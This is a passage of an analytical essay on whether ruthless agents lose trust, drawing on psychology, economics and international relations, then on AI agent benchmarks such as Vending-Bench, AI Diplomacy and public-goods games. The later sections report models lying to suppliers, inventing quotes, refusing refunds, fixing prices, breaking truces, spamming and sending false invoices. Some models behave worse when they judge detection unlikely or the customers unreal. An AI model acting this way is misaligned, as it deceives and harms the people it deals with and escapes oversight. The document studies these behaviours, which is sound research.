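In 2016, Everett and colleagues looked at participants' own opinions and found that participants did not simply prefer people who agreed with them. Participants who would have pushed the stranger mostly trusted sacrificers and refusers equally. Of those who thought pushing was not wrong at all, 35 per cent would still rather have played with a refuser, while only 6 per cent of those who thought it very wrong would rather have played with a sacrificer. Everett and colleagues suggest that people like both refusers and people who resemble themselves, and that these preferences cancel out in participants who would have pushed.

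Bostyn and colleagues point out that people in the 2018 studies favoured those who agreed with them. Those studies made the usual adjustment for each participant's opinion, which accounts for the possibility that sacrificers are more trusting in general, but not that they are more trusting of other sacrificers. The trust ratings of pandemic leaders have the same weakness. The votes are harder to explain by agreement, because the adjustment there does account for people voting for a candidate they agree with.

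Another way to compare the explanations is to set participants' own opinions beside the partners they wanted. In the studies by Everett and colleagues that report both, the figures are:

| Dilemma | Would refuse the killing, or help family | Preferred a partner who would |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge (2016) | 70–73% | 70–80% |
| Trapdoor (2016) | 61% | 65% |
| Footbridge and vaccine (2018) | 68–69% | 68–70% |
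| Diverting the trolley (2016) | 28% | 36% |
| Trapped soldier (2016) | 25% | 41% |
| Family or strangers (2018) | 70–79% | 53–62% |

People's choice of partner broadly followed their own opinions, as Bostyn and colleagues would expect. But if agreement were all that mattered, and some people didn't care whom they played with, the figures in the last column should be closer to 50 per cent than those in the middle column. This is true of the last three rows but not of the first three, where one person uses another as a tool. In those cases, at least as many people wanted to play with refusers as agreed with them. So refusers probably get some extra trust in such cases, though much less than the early experiments suggested.

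If people mostly trust those who agree with them, how much a maximiser loses by being open about its views depends on its partners, and it may even gain among people who also think the end justifies the means. A preference for like-minded partners would also bring similar agents together. In Alger and Weibull's model, such sorting helps moral motives spread even when nobody can see those motives. But sorting by stated views would help only if people who gave the same answers also behaved alike when it mattered.

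### Is the trust earned?

Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma ...*, compared people's expectations with what refusers and sacrificers did. In their trust game, the first player could keep 20 cents or send it to the second player. If sent, the money tripled to 60 cents, and the second player could return any part of it.

Of the 168 first players, those paired with a refuser sent the money 69 per cent of the time and those paired with a sacrificer 58 per cent. The paper's regression implies a larger gap of 21 points, so the exact size is uncertain. The second players were 72 people who had answered the trapdoor dilemma themselves. Refusers returned 33.2 per cent of the 60 cents and sacrificers 34.4 per cent. Both shares come to about 20 cents, so first players who trusted either type broke even on average.

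The results for generosity were similar. People guessed that refusers would give 30 per cent of a sum to a stranger and sacrificers 24 per cent. Refusers actually gave 22 per cent and sacrificers 24 per cent.

The study had only 72 second players, so it could have missed a modest difference in honesty. Capraro and colleagues calculate that someone who began with an open mind should now be 92 per cent sure that there is no difference. Bostyn and Roets also found in 2017 that refusers were no more trustworthy in a hypothetical trust game. But refusers were more cooperative, as others expected, in a hypothetical game in which four people contribute to a common fund.

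In the 2018 prisoner's dilemma, participants who had given the consequentialist answer themselves cooperated 77 per cent of the time and the others 64 per cent. Non-consequentialists cooperated with consequentialists only 55 per cent of the time, which brought down their average. They cooperated with each other 73 per cent of the time, about as often as consequentialists cooperated with them (72 per cent), so the overall gap doesn't show that consequentialists are nicer. These experiments give little reason to expect a refuser to treat an anonymous stranger better than a sacrificer would.

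People may trust refusers more because, as Everett and colleagues suggest, someone who says that lying is always wrong will look like a hypocrite if caught in a lie, whereas a consequentialist can find an excuse. Taking the strict position would therefore be riskier for dishonest people, which would make it a fairly reliable sign of honesty. But this can work only if others remember what the person said and later find out what they did, whereas in a one-off game between strangers, anyone can condemn killing and then keep all the money.

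A sign of trustworthiness should be more reliable if it takes some effort or sacrifice. Punishing someone, for example, usually takes more effort than giving an opinion about a trolley problem. Everett and colleagues mention research by Jordan, Bloom and Rand, who found that people trust those who punish unfairness towards others, and that those who punish are in fact more trustworthy.

Refusers might also be more loyal to people they know. Deontological ethics puts great weight on duties to family, friends and colleagues, and games between anonymous strangers can't show whether refusers take these duties more seriously. If they do, people may be right to want refusers as friends, even if it is a mistake to expect more money back from them in a trust game.

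### From sacrificers to maximisers

A sacrificer in these experiments is not necessarily a maximiser, since most people who would push the stranger are not committed utilitarians. Everett and colleagues cite findings that such people are generally no more impartial than other people, less averse to harming others in everyday life, and more likely to have antisocial traits. Participants may have sensed this and distrusted sacrificers for seeming callous. If so, they might feel differently about someone who was plainly devoted to the general good but would do anything to promote it.

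What people say about a dilemma may also differ from what they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared hypothetical answers with behaviour in a dilemma where the harm was an electric shock to mice. The answers were poor predictors of the behaviour.

A maximiser has another reason not to give its real opinion. Participants in all the trust experiments took their partners' answers as sincere, and in the footbridge case a partner could have gained trust by condemning the killing, without losing anything. A maximiser that knew this would condemn the killing. The experiments therefore measure what an agent loses by being openly ruthless, which it has no need to be unless others can check what it says.

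People also want different qualities in different partners. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate deontological answers with warmth and utilitarian answers with competence. Someone choosing a friend will probably care most about warmth, but someone choosing a lawyer may prefer competence and even welcome some ruthlessness on their behalf.

None of these dilemmas involves a distant goal, since the trolley will kill the five workers within moments. The 20 or 30 cents at stake also don't tempt anyone very much. Capraro and colleagues think sacrificers might become less trustworthy than refusers if the stakes were very large. Sobel's hidden enemy would behave this way.

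## Do ruthless people, firms and states pay for it in practice?

Careers, businesses and treaties are a harder test of whether ruthlessness is a disadvantage than those experiments, because they last for years and a betrayal can bring far larger gains. But researchers can't randomly assign people, firms or states to be ruthless, so they have to compare those that already behave ruthlessly with those that don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

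### Selfish and combative people at work

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020, *People with disagreeable personalities ...*) studied whether selfish and aggressive people gain more power in their careers. Psychologists call such people disagreeable. They tend to be quarrelsome, cold and callous, and to deceive others for their own gain. The participants had filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities. About 14 years later, 457 of them reported their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. Another 214 took part in a second study, in which coworkers also rated them.

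Disagreeable people had gained about as much power as agreeable ones. A person one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.05 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.02 more in the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. For extraversion, the figure was about 0.25 in both studies. The researchers found no evidence that disagreeable people did better in harsh workplaces than in friendly ones.

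The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, and intimidating people tended to have more power. But disagreeable people were also less generous and caring, and such people tended to have less power. Anderson and colleagues estimate that being one standard deviation more disagreeable added 0.11 standard deviations of power through aggression and removed 0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. These estimates are less secure than the main result because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, and some people may have become intimidating only after they gained power.

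This only partly supports faul_sname's claim. Selfish people seem to lose something through poor relations with colleagues, but they reach powerful positions as often as anyone else.

A maximiser might do better than the disagreeable people in the study. It would have no reason to be rude when it gained nothing by it, and it could intimidate some colleagues while being generous to others. Political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, was the behaviour most closely linked to power in the study, and disagreeable people did no more of it than others. The study therefore measures the effects of a bad temper as well as selfishness. A charming maximiser might have counted as agreeable, since the personality scores came from the participants' own answers.

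The researchers also excluded anyone in the first sample who worked in an organisation with fewer than five employees, so a person whose colleagues had driven them into self-employment would not have counted. The study didn't examine whether disagreeable people keep power once they have it. Anderson suggested in Medical Xpress (2020) that disagreeable politicians might have more trouble maintaining the alliances they need, but the study didn't cover electoral politics.

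### Firms that give up their profits

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained nonprofit organisations as a response to distrust. A nonprofit can make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control the organisation. Those people therefore gain less by cheating customers, which matters most when customers can't judge what they are getting. For example, a family paying for a relative's care may not know that the nursing home keeps residents calm with sedatives to save money.

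Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, showed that even a completely selfish founder may choose nonprofit status for this reason. In their model, the founder is paid before deciding on quality, which no court can verify. A founder who runs a nonprofit can spend the surplus only on perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less to them than cash. Poor quality also hurts the founder in non-financial ways, such as a loss of standing or a bad conscience.

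Suppose that parents would pay a nursery $100 a week for good teachers and $60 for poor ones. Good teachers cost $50 and poor ones $30. Hiring poor teachers damages the founder's standing by the equivalent of $15, and a dollar of perquisites is worth 70 cents to the founder. Once the parents have paid, a for-profit founder saves $20 by hiring poor teachers, which is more than $15. For a nonprofit founder the same saving is worth only $14, so they hire good teachers. Parents foresee both decisions:

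| | For-profit nursery | Nonprofit nursery |
|---|---|---|
| Fee parents will pay | $60 | $100 |
| Cost of teachers | $30 | $50 |
| Surplus | $30 | $50 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $30 | $35 |
| Damage to the founder's standing | $15 | $0 |
| **Founder's total** | **$15** | **$35** |

The founder gains $20 a week by giving up the right to the profits. This works only because the founder already had some reason not to cheat, and nonprofit status weakens the temptation enough for even a modest reason to outweigh it. If poor teaching neither damaged their standing nor troubled their conscience, they would hire poor teachers in either kind of nursery, and parents would pay $60 to both.

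Nonprofit status is also less attractive in a very profitable business, so the founders with the most to gain from their customers are the least likely to bind themselves this way. If parents would pay $100 more for either quality of teaching, the for-profit founder would get $115 and the nonprofit founder $105.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) objects that managers want leisure as well as money. Poor quality usually takes less effort, so the manager of a nonprofit also has a reason to cheat. If hiring poor teachers saved the nursery's founder $10 worth of effort, their total gain would be $24, and they would do it despite the $15 of damage.

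### Do customers reward the restraint?

Nursing homes offer one of the better tests, because the United States has many for-profit and many nonprofit ones. Healthier people might choose one kind more often, so Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) compared the two by using the fact that where patients go depends partly on which kind is closer. They studied patients across the country who entered a home after hospital treatment in 2004 and early 2005. Those in nonprofit homes returned to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and ability to function. The method assumes that distance is unrelated to patients' health, which would be wrong if, say, nonprofits tended to be in healthier neighbourhoods.

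The difference also appears where Hansmann's theory predicts it. Chou's *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (2002) found that nonprofit homes gave better care than for-profit homes only to residents who had no family members to keep an eye on the home. *Ownership and quality in markets with asymmetric information* (2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota did worse especially on aspects of quality that residents and families find hard to observe.

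Nonprofits probably do treat people who can't check on them somewhat better than for-profit firms do, although earlier reviews of quality were inconclusive. But a firm gains from its restraint only if customers notice it, and many seem not to. In *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, Malani and David (2008) examined the advertising of more than 2,800 hospitals, nursing homes and child care centres. Fewer than 7.5 per cent of the nonprofits mentioned their status in telephone directory listings, and only 25 per cent did so on their home page. Three hospital marketing directors said they would mention it because customers viewed it favourably, but none knew whether their current directory advertisements did.

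There is little direct evidence that nonprofit status itself attracts customers. In an earlier survey that Malani and David describe, only 56 per cent of parents with children at nonprofit day care centres knew that the centre was a nonprofit, and 14 per cent said this had mattered to their choice. In Chou's study, residents without family had the most to gain from a nonprofit home, but apparently did not seek one out. Customers may still choose nonprofits for their good reputation without knowing their legal status.

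Donors may reward nonprofit status more than customers do. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a donor can't take the money back or switch to another supplier, and rarely has a contract that says how the organisation must spend it. Tax relief could explain some donations, but the Sierra Club, an American conservation group founded in 1892, is older than the modern income tax. Volunteers, who can't deduct their time from their taxes, supply nearly 40 per cent of the labour in American nonprofits.

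### Leaders who break alliances

Governments often make and break promises in public, so other governments should be able to punish them for it. Earlier researchers looked for the effects of reputation in international crises, with little success. One difficulty is that governments choose which crises to enter, and may avoid crises where a bad reputation would hurt them.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, compared pairs of states and found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form another while still in office. Tracking violations by leader rather than by state makes sense if a new government can start with a clean reputation.

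Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, accepted that reputation matters but objected that Gibler's models didn't consider how a state's power and form of government might change its effect. A small state may have good reason to want a great power as an ally even if that power has broken its word before. Similarly, *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* finds that governments weigh a potential ally's reputation alongside other immediate concerns.

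A bad reputation evidently doesn't shut a state out of alliances altogether. States still ally with unreliable partners, and *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) tries to explain why. The practice is puzzling because an ally that may not turn up adds little to a state's fighting strength and does little to deter an attacker.

A broken alliance may also reveal little about the state that broke it. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is a useful signal only if unreliable partners are more likely to commit it than reliable ones. Even a very loyal ally, for example, might fail to send troops if an enemy had just invaded it. Other governments would then have no reason to trust it less, so a study that counts every violation equally will underestimate the penalty for real treachery.

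Breaking a security commitment can harm even a state that has no use for allies, because it can create more enemies. Andrew Blandford argues that when a state violates such a commitment, others may conclude that it lacks restraint and is therefore a threat. They have responded by forming alliances against it, arming themselves and refusing it informal cooperation.

### Governments that default on their debts

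A government that stops repaying foreign lenders breaks a promise that few courts can enforce. But it will usually want to borrow again, and lenders can then charge it higher interest for the default. The default premium is the extra interest it pays beyond what the state of its economy would justify. Finance & Development (2015), a magazine of the International Monetary Fund, reported that this premium is far higher than earlier work had suggested.

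Default can save a government money even if it then has to pay a high premium to borrow. Suppose that a government owes $100 billion and its lenders eventually settle for $60 billion. If it then pays 3 percentage points more interest on that $60 billion, it pays an extra $1.8 billion a year, or $18 billion over ten years, compared with the $40 billion it saved. But it may also have been unable to borrow for several years, and the crisis may have damaged its economy in ways that the premium doesn't measure.

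Lenders also consider why a government defaulted. In a 2007 book covering three centuries of international debt, the political scientist Michael Tomz argues that governments gain or lose standing with investors when they act differently from what investors expected. On this account, a government that keeps paying through a severe slump should improve its reputation, and one that defaults when it could easily have paid should badly damage its reputation. A default that investors expected should make less difference.

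Default is a poor measure of ruthlessness. A government may default because it has run out of money, or because it puts paying its citizens' pensions before repaying its lenders. A completely ruthless government may pay on time for a century because it always needs another loan.

### Betrayals that records miss or misrepresent

Records of broken promises leave out betrayals that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 suppliers each gain $10,000 by secretly using cheaper materials. Customers catch 20 of them, and each of those loses $40,000 in business. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find that cheating left each of them $30,000 worse off. But the other 80 kept their gains, so the 100 suppliers together made a net $200,000 by cheating.

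The evidence could also understate the penalties for betrayal. Agents that would lose most from betraying their partners have the strongest reason not to do it, so the states that break alliances may mostly be those that don't need allies much. The penalties they suffer would then look small, while other states may have kept their word because they would have suffered far more.

Anderson and colleagues largely avoided both problems by measuring personality before the participants' careers began, so their results include selfish people who were never caught and selfish people who behaved well because they feared the consequences. This is a good reason to give the study more weight than records of known betrayals, even though disagreeableness is only a rough measure of willingness to use any means.

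### When the penalty appears

Ruthlessness should do the most harm to agents that expect to deal with the same partners again. This may be why default is expensive for governments, which nearly always need new loans. Broken alliances matter less to a leader who is about to leave office. But the career studies found no evidence that people can escape a bad reputation by moving on. Disagreeable people who had often changed employers gained no more power than those who had stayed, possibly because their new colleagues soon found out what they were like.

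Partners also need information about past conduct or the quality of what they are getting. *Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Jones, Propper and Smith, 2017) examines what happened when consumers suddenly got better information about American nursing homes. The share of nonprofits fell as some closed and others became for-profit businesses, and the worst nonprofits were the most likely to do either. Some low-quality homes had apparently been benefiting from the good reputation of nonprofits. Better information can therefore help partners penalise bad conduct directly, but it also makes a visible promise of restraint, such as nonprofit status, less valuable.

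Outside experts can supply the information instead. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits because the Gemological Institute of America can certify their stones. The institute itself is a nonprofit, presumably to reassure buyers that the sellers haven't corrupted it.

Finally, partners must be able to go elsewhere. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that doctors' practices, unlike many hospitals, are for-profit partly because a patient can easily get a second opinion or change doctors. A professor whose skills are useful only to a university, and whose city has only one of that standard, can't leave so easily and needs protection before taking the job.

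Where customers have a choice, ruthless firms may avoid the penalty by behaving better. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that for-profit nursing homes provided better care in markets where nonprofits had a larger share. This may be because people who can't judge quality choose nonprofits, which leaves for-profit homes with customers who can. In such a market, a comparison of the two kinds of home might show little difference in quality or profits, even though the for-profit homes behaved well only because their customers could leave.

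## How do AI agents fare when they are told to win, or trained to keep rules?

Researchers can give AI agents the same money and the same goal and compare how the honest and dishonest ones do, which they can't do with two people's careers. They can also often read what an agent wrote to itself before it acted. But models that lie more also differ from other models in memory and bargaining skill, so comparing their earnings doesn't isolate the effect of ruthlessness.

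### A year with a vending machine

The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the first version as a test of whether a language model could stay coherent through a long task. Every model went wrong in some runs because it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some wholesalers try to exploit it by quoting unreasonable prices or changing the terms after it has agreed. The agent pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in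 a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The agent is told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its final bank balance, and that nothing else counts. This gives it a maximiser's goal with a one-year horizon. Its training may still have left it with concerns about how it pursues that goal, and models have responded to the same instructions very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 told suppliers the truth about other suppliers' prices and refunded every customer who complained about a faulty item. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers and paid no refunds, though both models received hundreds of refund requests.

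At first, ruthlessness seemed to pay. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned far more than its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Later results are more mixed. These are average balances for models that ran a machine alone, with their reported conduct in either version of the test:

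| Model | Average balance alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
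| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Avoided refunds, coordinated prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

The two models that told suppliers the truth, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5, came first and last in the table. Astra is newer and more capable, which evidently mattered more than honesty. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, is a fairer comparison. It lied and earned about $1,100 less, but that gap is about as large as the uncertainty Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so it doesn't show that honesty was an advantage.

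### What a lie to a supplier is worth

A single lie can still be profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused to give. The second supplier matched the false price. If the vending machine sells each soda for $2.00, the lie raises the profit per soda from 65 cents to $1.00.

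In another run, Opus 5.5 took about 21% off the prices it had paid and presented the results as its last distributor's prices. It also said it had dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45, when it actually charged $2.55.

An agent can also get low prices honestly. Andon Labs found that the most successful models tend to buy cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. An honest agent therefore gives up only the extra discount that lying would add, which may be very little for a good negotiator.

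Claude Opus 4.8 might seem to show that scruples are expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deception common in recent Claude models, and also found that it earned much less than they did. But most of the reasons had little to do with honesty:

- It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership", which is about what Opus 5.5 has left after a whole year.
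- It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained.
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Opus 4.7 invented quotes, so some of the difference in prices may be due to its lies. The rest looks like poor management. Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, though it still earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled Opus 4.8's memory, so it had to summarise its past more often and lost track of details.

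Training an agent to be more honest might still make it less suspicious. Adriani and Sonderegger assume something similar about people in their model, where trustworthy people expect others to be like themselves. If so, scruples could hurt an agent indirectly, because it would fail to notice when others lack them. But a rule against lying doesn't require an agent to believe what it hears, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that an honest agent can cope with dishonest suppliers.

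### When agents compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send each other money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. A ruthless agent here faces rivals that can retaliate.

GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 here without inventing quotes or refusing refunds, although it had earned about $3,400 less when each ran a machine alone. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a later round Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

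The July round was closer. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 broke eleven truces and Sol broke two. Opus 5 had earned $11,182 when it ran alone, the record at the time, and some news reports confused that figure with the competition results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, says that Opus 5 earned it in competition.

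In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of the three agents colluded, but all of them lied to suppliers.

In three pairs of models, the one that earned less alone earned more in competition:

| Pair | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | $7,524 and $10,937 | GPT-5.5 finished ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 | $9,619 and $11,182 | About $7,400 and $7,000 |
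| Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | $9,235 and $10,537 | $8,094 and $7,930 |

The first model in each pair also had the better record. Sol broke fewer truces than Opus 5, and Andon Labs says Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than Opus 5.5. This is what faul_sname would predict, because simulated customers and suppliers can do little about an agent that cheats them, while rivals can refuse its offers or undercut it.

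The pattern is suggestive but weak. The last two gaps in the Arena are only about $400 and $160, and each round consists of a few games. Competition also requires different skills, such as setting prices. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so a model that prices well may win whatever its morals. Opus 4.8 lost sales because it charged much more than its rivals for a Coke, which it called "premium positioning".

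### Price agreements and broken truces

The agents' price agreements resemble a prisoner's dilemma. In the July round, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192. If its rivals respond with a price war that leaves each agent $5 a day, the betrayer gains $127 on the first day and loses $60 on every later day, compared with keeping its word. After three days of price war, it is worse off overall. Betrayal is therefore worthwhile only if the rivals are slow to respond, if they soon forgive, or if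 the agreement would not have lasted anyway.

The agents also know that the year will end, so the backward reasoning Hodgson applied to the ruler's punishments would undermine any agreement between agents known to care only about their balances. Opus 5's rivals nevertheless made truces with it, and it broke eleven. The rivals couldn't move their machines to another site, and after a betrayal a new truce may still have looked better than a price war.

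However, keeping a price agreement is not clearly honest, because the agents cooperate at their customers' expense. Opus 4.8 once raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent after agreeing to collude. If a drink costs the seller $1.50 and used to sell for $2.00, that increase raises the profit on it from 50 cents to $1.18. An agent that breaks such an agreement cheats its partners but gives its customers a better price.

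A scrupulous agent would refuse to join a cartel at all. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it. GPT-5.5 took part in some cartels in an early round but accepted no such offers in the round with Fable 5. An agent that never agrees to a truce can't break one, so a count of broken truces alone can mislead.

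Fable 5 also sought a more lasting advantage by planning to become a competitor's wholesaler, which would make the competitor depend on it and let it influence the competitor's prices. A patient maximiser has the most reason to betray its partners for a permanent gain like this. The plan evidently didn't bring Fable 5 enough to win.

### Why the well-behaved agents behaved well

An agent's written reasoning is some evidence of its motives, although it may not show what caused a decision. When Opus 4.8 turned down one offer to collude, it wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". It did collude on other occasions, when it thought the rules allowed it. Andon Labs concluded that the model declined unethical actions mainly because it feared the consequences. Opus 4.8's reasons are those of a maximiser that expects to be caught. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had expressed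 a process concern, writing that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how harmful it is. If so, Fable 5 roughly follows the rule Gillen expected to be easy to learn, which is to be honest unless you can definitely get away with lying.

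Andon Labs ran other business simulations to compare how often the two models colluded. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordinating prices.

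Both models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Some of this conduct could be like bluffing at poker, which a person can do and still be honest elsewhere. But an agent that behaves badly whenever it believes no real person will suffer is safe only if it can tell when its actions would hurt real people.

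The rivals in the Arena couldn't read this reasoning. They saw only prices, emails and payments, so they had to decide whether to trust an agent while knowing much less about its motives than Andon Labs did. The Arena therefore tests how agents respond to betrayal rather than whether they avoid agents with bad motives.

### What the simulation leaves out

Above all, a model that betrayed everyone in one run of Vending-Bench could start the next with a clean record. According to TechFeed, agents in the July round knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was running which machine. But a real company choosing an AI agent to buy from could look up how the agent's model had treated others.

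Mistreating customers also doesn't seem to reduce later sales. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales, but not how the machine's operator has treated earlier customers. If refusing refunds doesn't affect sales, each refusal increases profit. A real operator might lose regular customers or have to return the money through the customer's bank.

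Agents can report each other to management. Opus 4.8 considered this while thinking about collusion, but decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules. The threat of a report may do little to deter an agent that can describe what it is doing as innocent.

The response to misconduct can be faster in the real world. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. One agent, Qwen 3.8, sent so many unsolicited emails that its email providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on the website Hacker News and sent them so much spam that one user complained publicly.

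After 72 hours the seven agents had no revenue and had spent nearly $3,200 on model fees and purchases. This doesn't show that ruthlessness made them fail, because Bottleneck Labs says that the invoices were voided immediately, so nobody had much chance to pay them, and that most of the agents were inactive most of the time. But the blocked email account is a small example of partner choice. The providers stopped dealing with Qwen without needing to know its motives, which cut it off from every possible customer at once.

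Andon Labs has since begun a similar test with real businesses, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The businesses shown there have made at most a handful of sales and are losing money, so there are no profits yet to compare between honest and dishonest agents.

### Diplomacy

Deception did better in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete to control Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any of them can promise support and attack instead. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the publication Every reported on AI Diplomacy, a version in which language models play each other.

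OpenAI's o3 was the most successful model, largely because it was good at deceiving its opponents. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with Claude Opus 4 as its ally. But o3 persuaded Opus to join a coalition against Gemini by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. Then o3 betrayed Opus, eliminated it and won.

Opus lost because it believed a false promise. A more suspicious model could have checked the rules without lying. Diplomacy also rewards betrayal more than most dealings do. Only one player can win, so every alliance must eventually end. A well-timed attack can leave the former ally too weak to retaliate, and the attacker keeps the territory it takes.

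Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win a game of Diplomacy, and it relied more on skilful moves than on lies.

### Reasoning models and the common fund

Economists use public-goods games to study whether people will contribute to something that benefits everyone. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested several AI models in such a game. Each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them in a common fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping them is always better for that player. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

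GPT-4o, which answers without first reasoning at length, contributed 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which does reason first, contributed 20 per cent. At those rates, a group of four GPT-4o players would average 196 points each, and a group of four o1 players 120. In a mixed group, however, a player who keeps the points always finishes the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes, because both get the same share of the fund. Free-riders therefore do better than the contributors in their own group, but they put that group at a disadvantage when it competes with more cooperative groups.

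*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a game where agents could also spend points to reward contributors or punish free-riders. Some ordinary language models kept cooperating at a high level over many rounds, while reasoning models such as o1 struggled to. The ability to punish should have helped them, but punishing uses a player's own points to benefit the group, so a selfish player would rather leave it to others.

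These results fit the envelope game's assumption that an agent that stops to calculate is more likely to betray you, but the models tested are now old. GPT-6 Astra also reasons before it acts, yet it never lied in Vending-Bench. Reasoning probably makes a model better at finding the selfish option, and training then affects whether the model takes it.

### Agents trained to have scruples

Training simple agents that differ only in their rewards lets researchers separate scruples from skill, which comparing finished models can't do. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi had such agents learn to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error. A selfish agent's reward is its own points, and a utilitarian agent's is the total for both players. A norm-following agent is penalized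 whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

That penalty is a process concern, because it depends on what the agent did, not on how many points anyone got. If it is large enough, it removes the temptation to betray a cooperator, as guilt does. The utilitarian agent doesn't need a penalty, because betrayal lowers the total it is trying to raise.

Agents in these experiments could not choose their partners. Musolesi, Hailes and Nicolas Anastassacos had already studied partner choice in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). Each agent tried to maximise its own points and could choose partners based on their past moves. The agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. They had no built-in moral rules, but they came to behave somewhat like rule-keepers because defectors lost partners.

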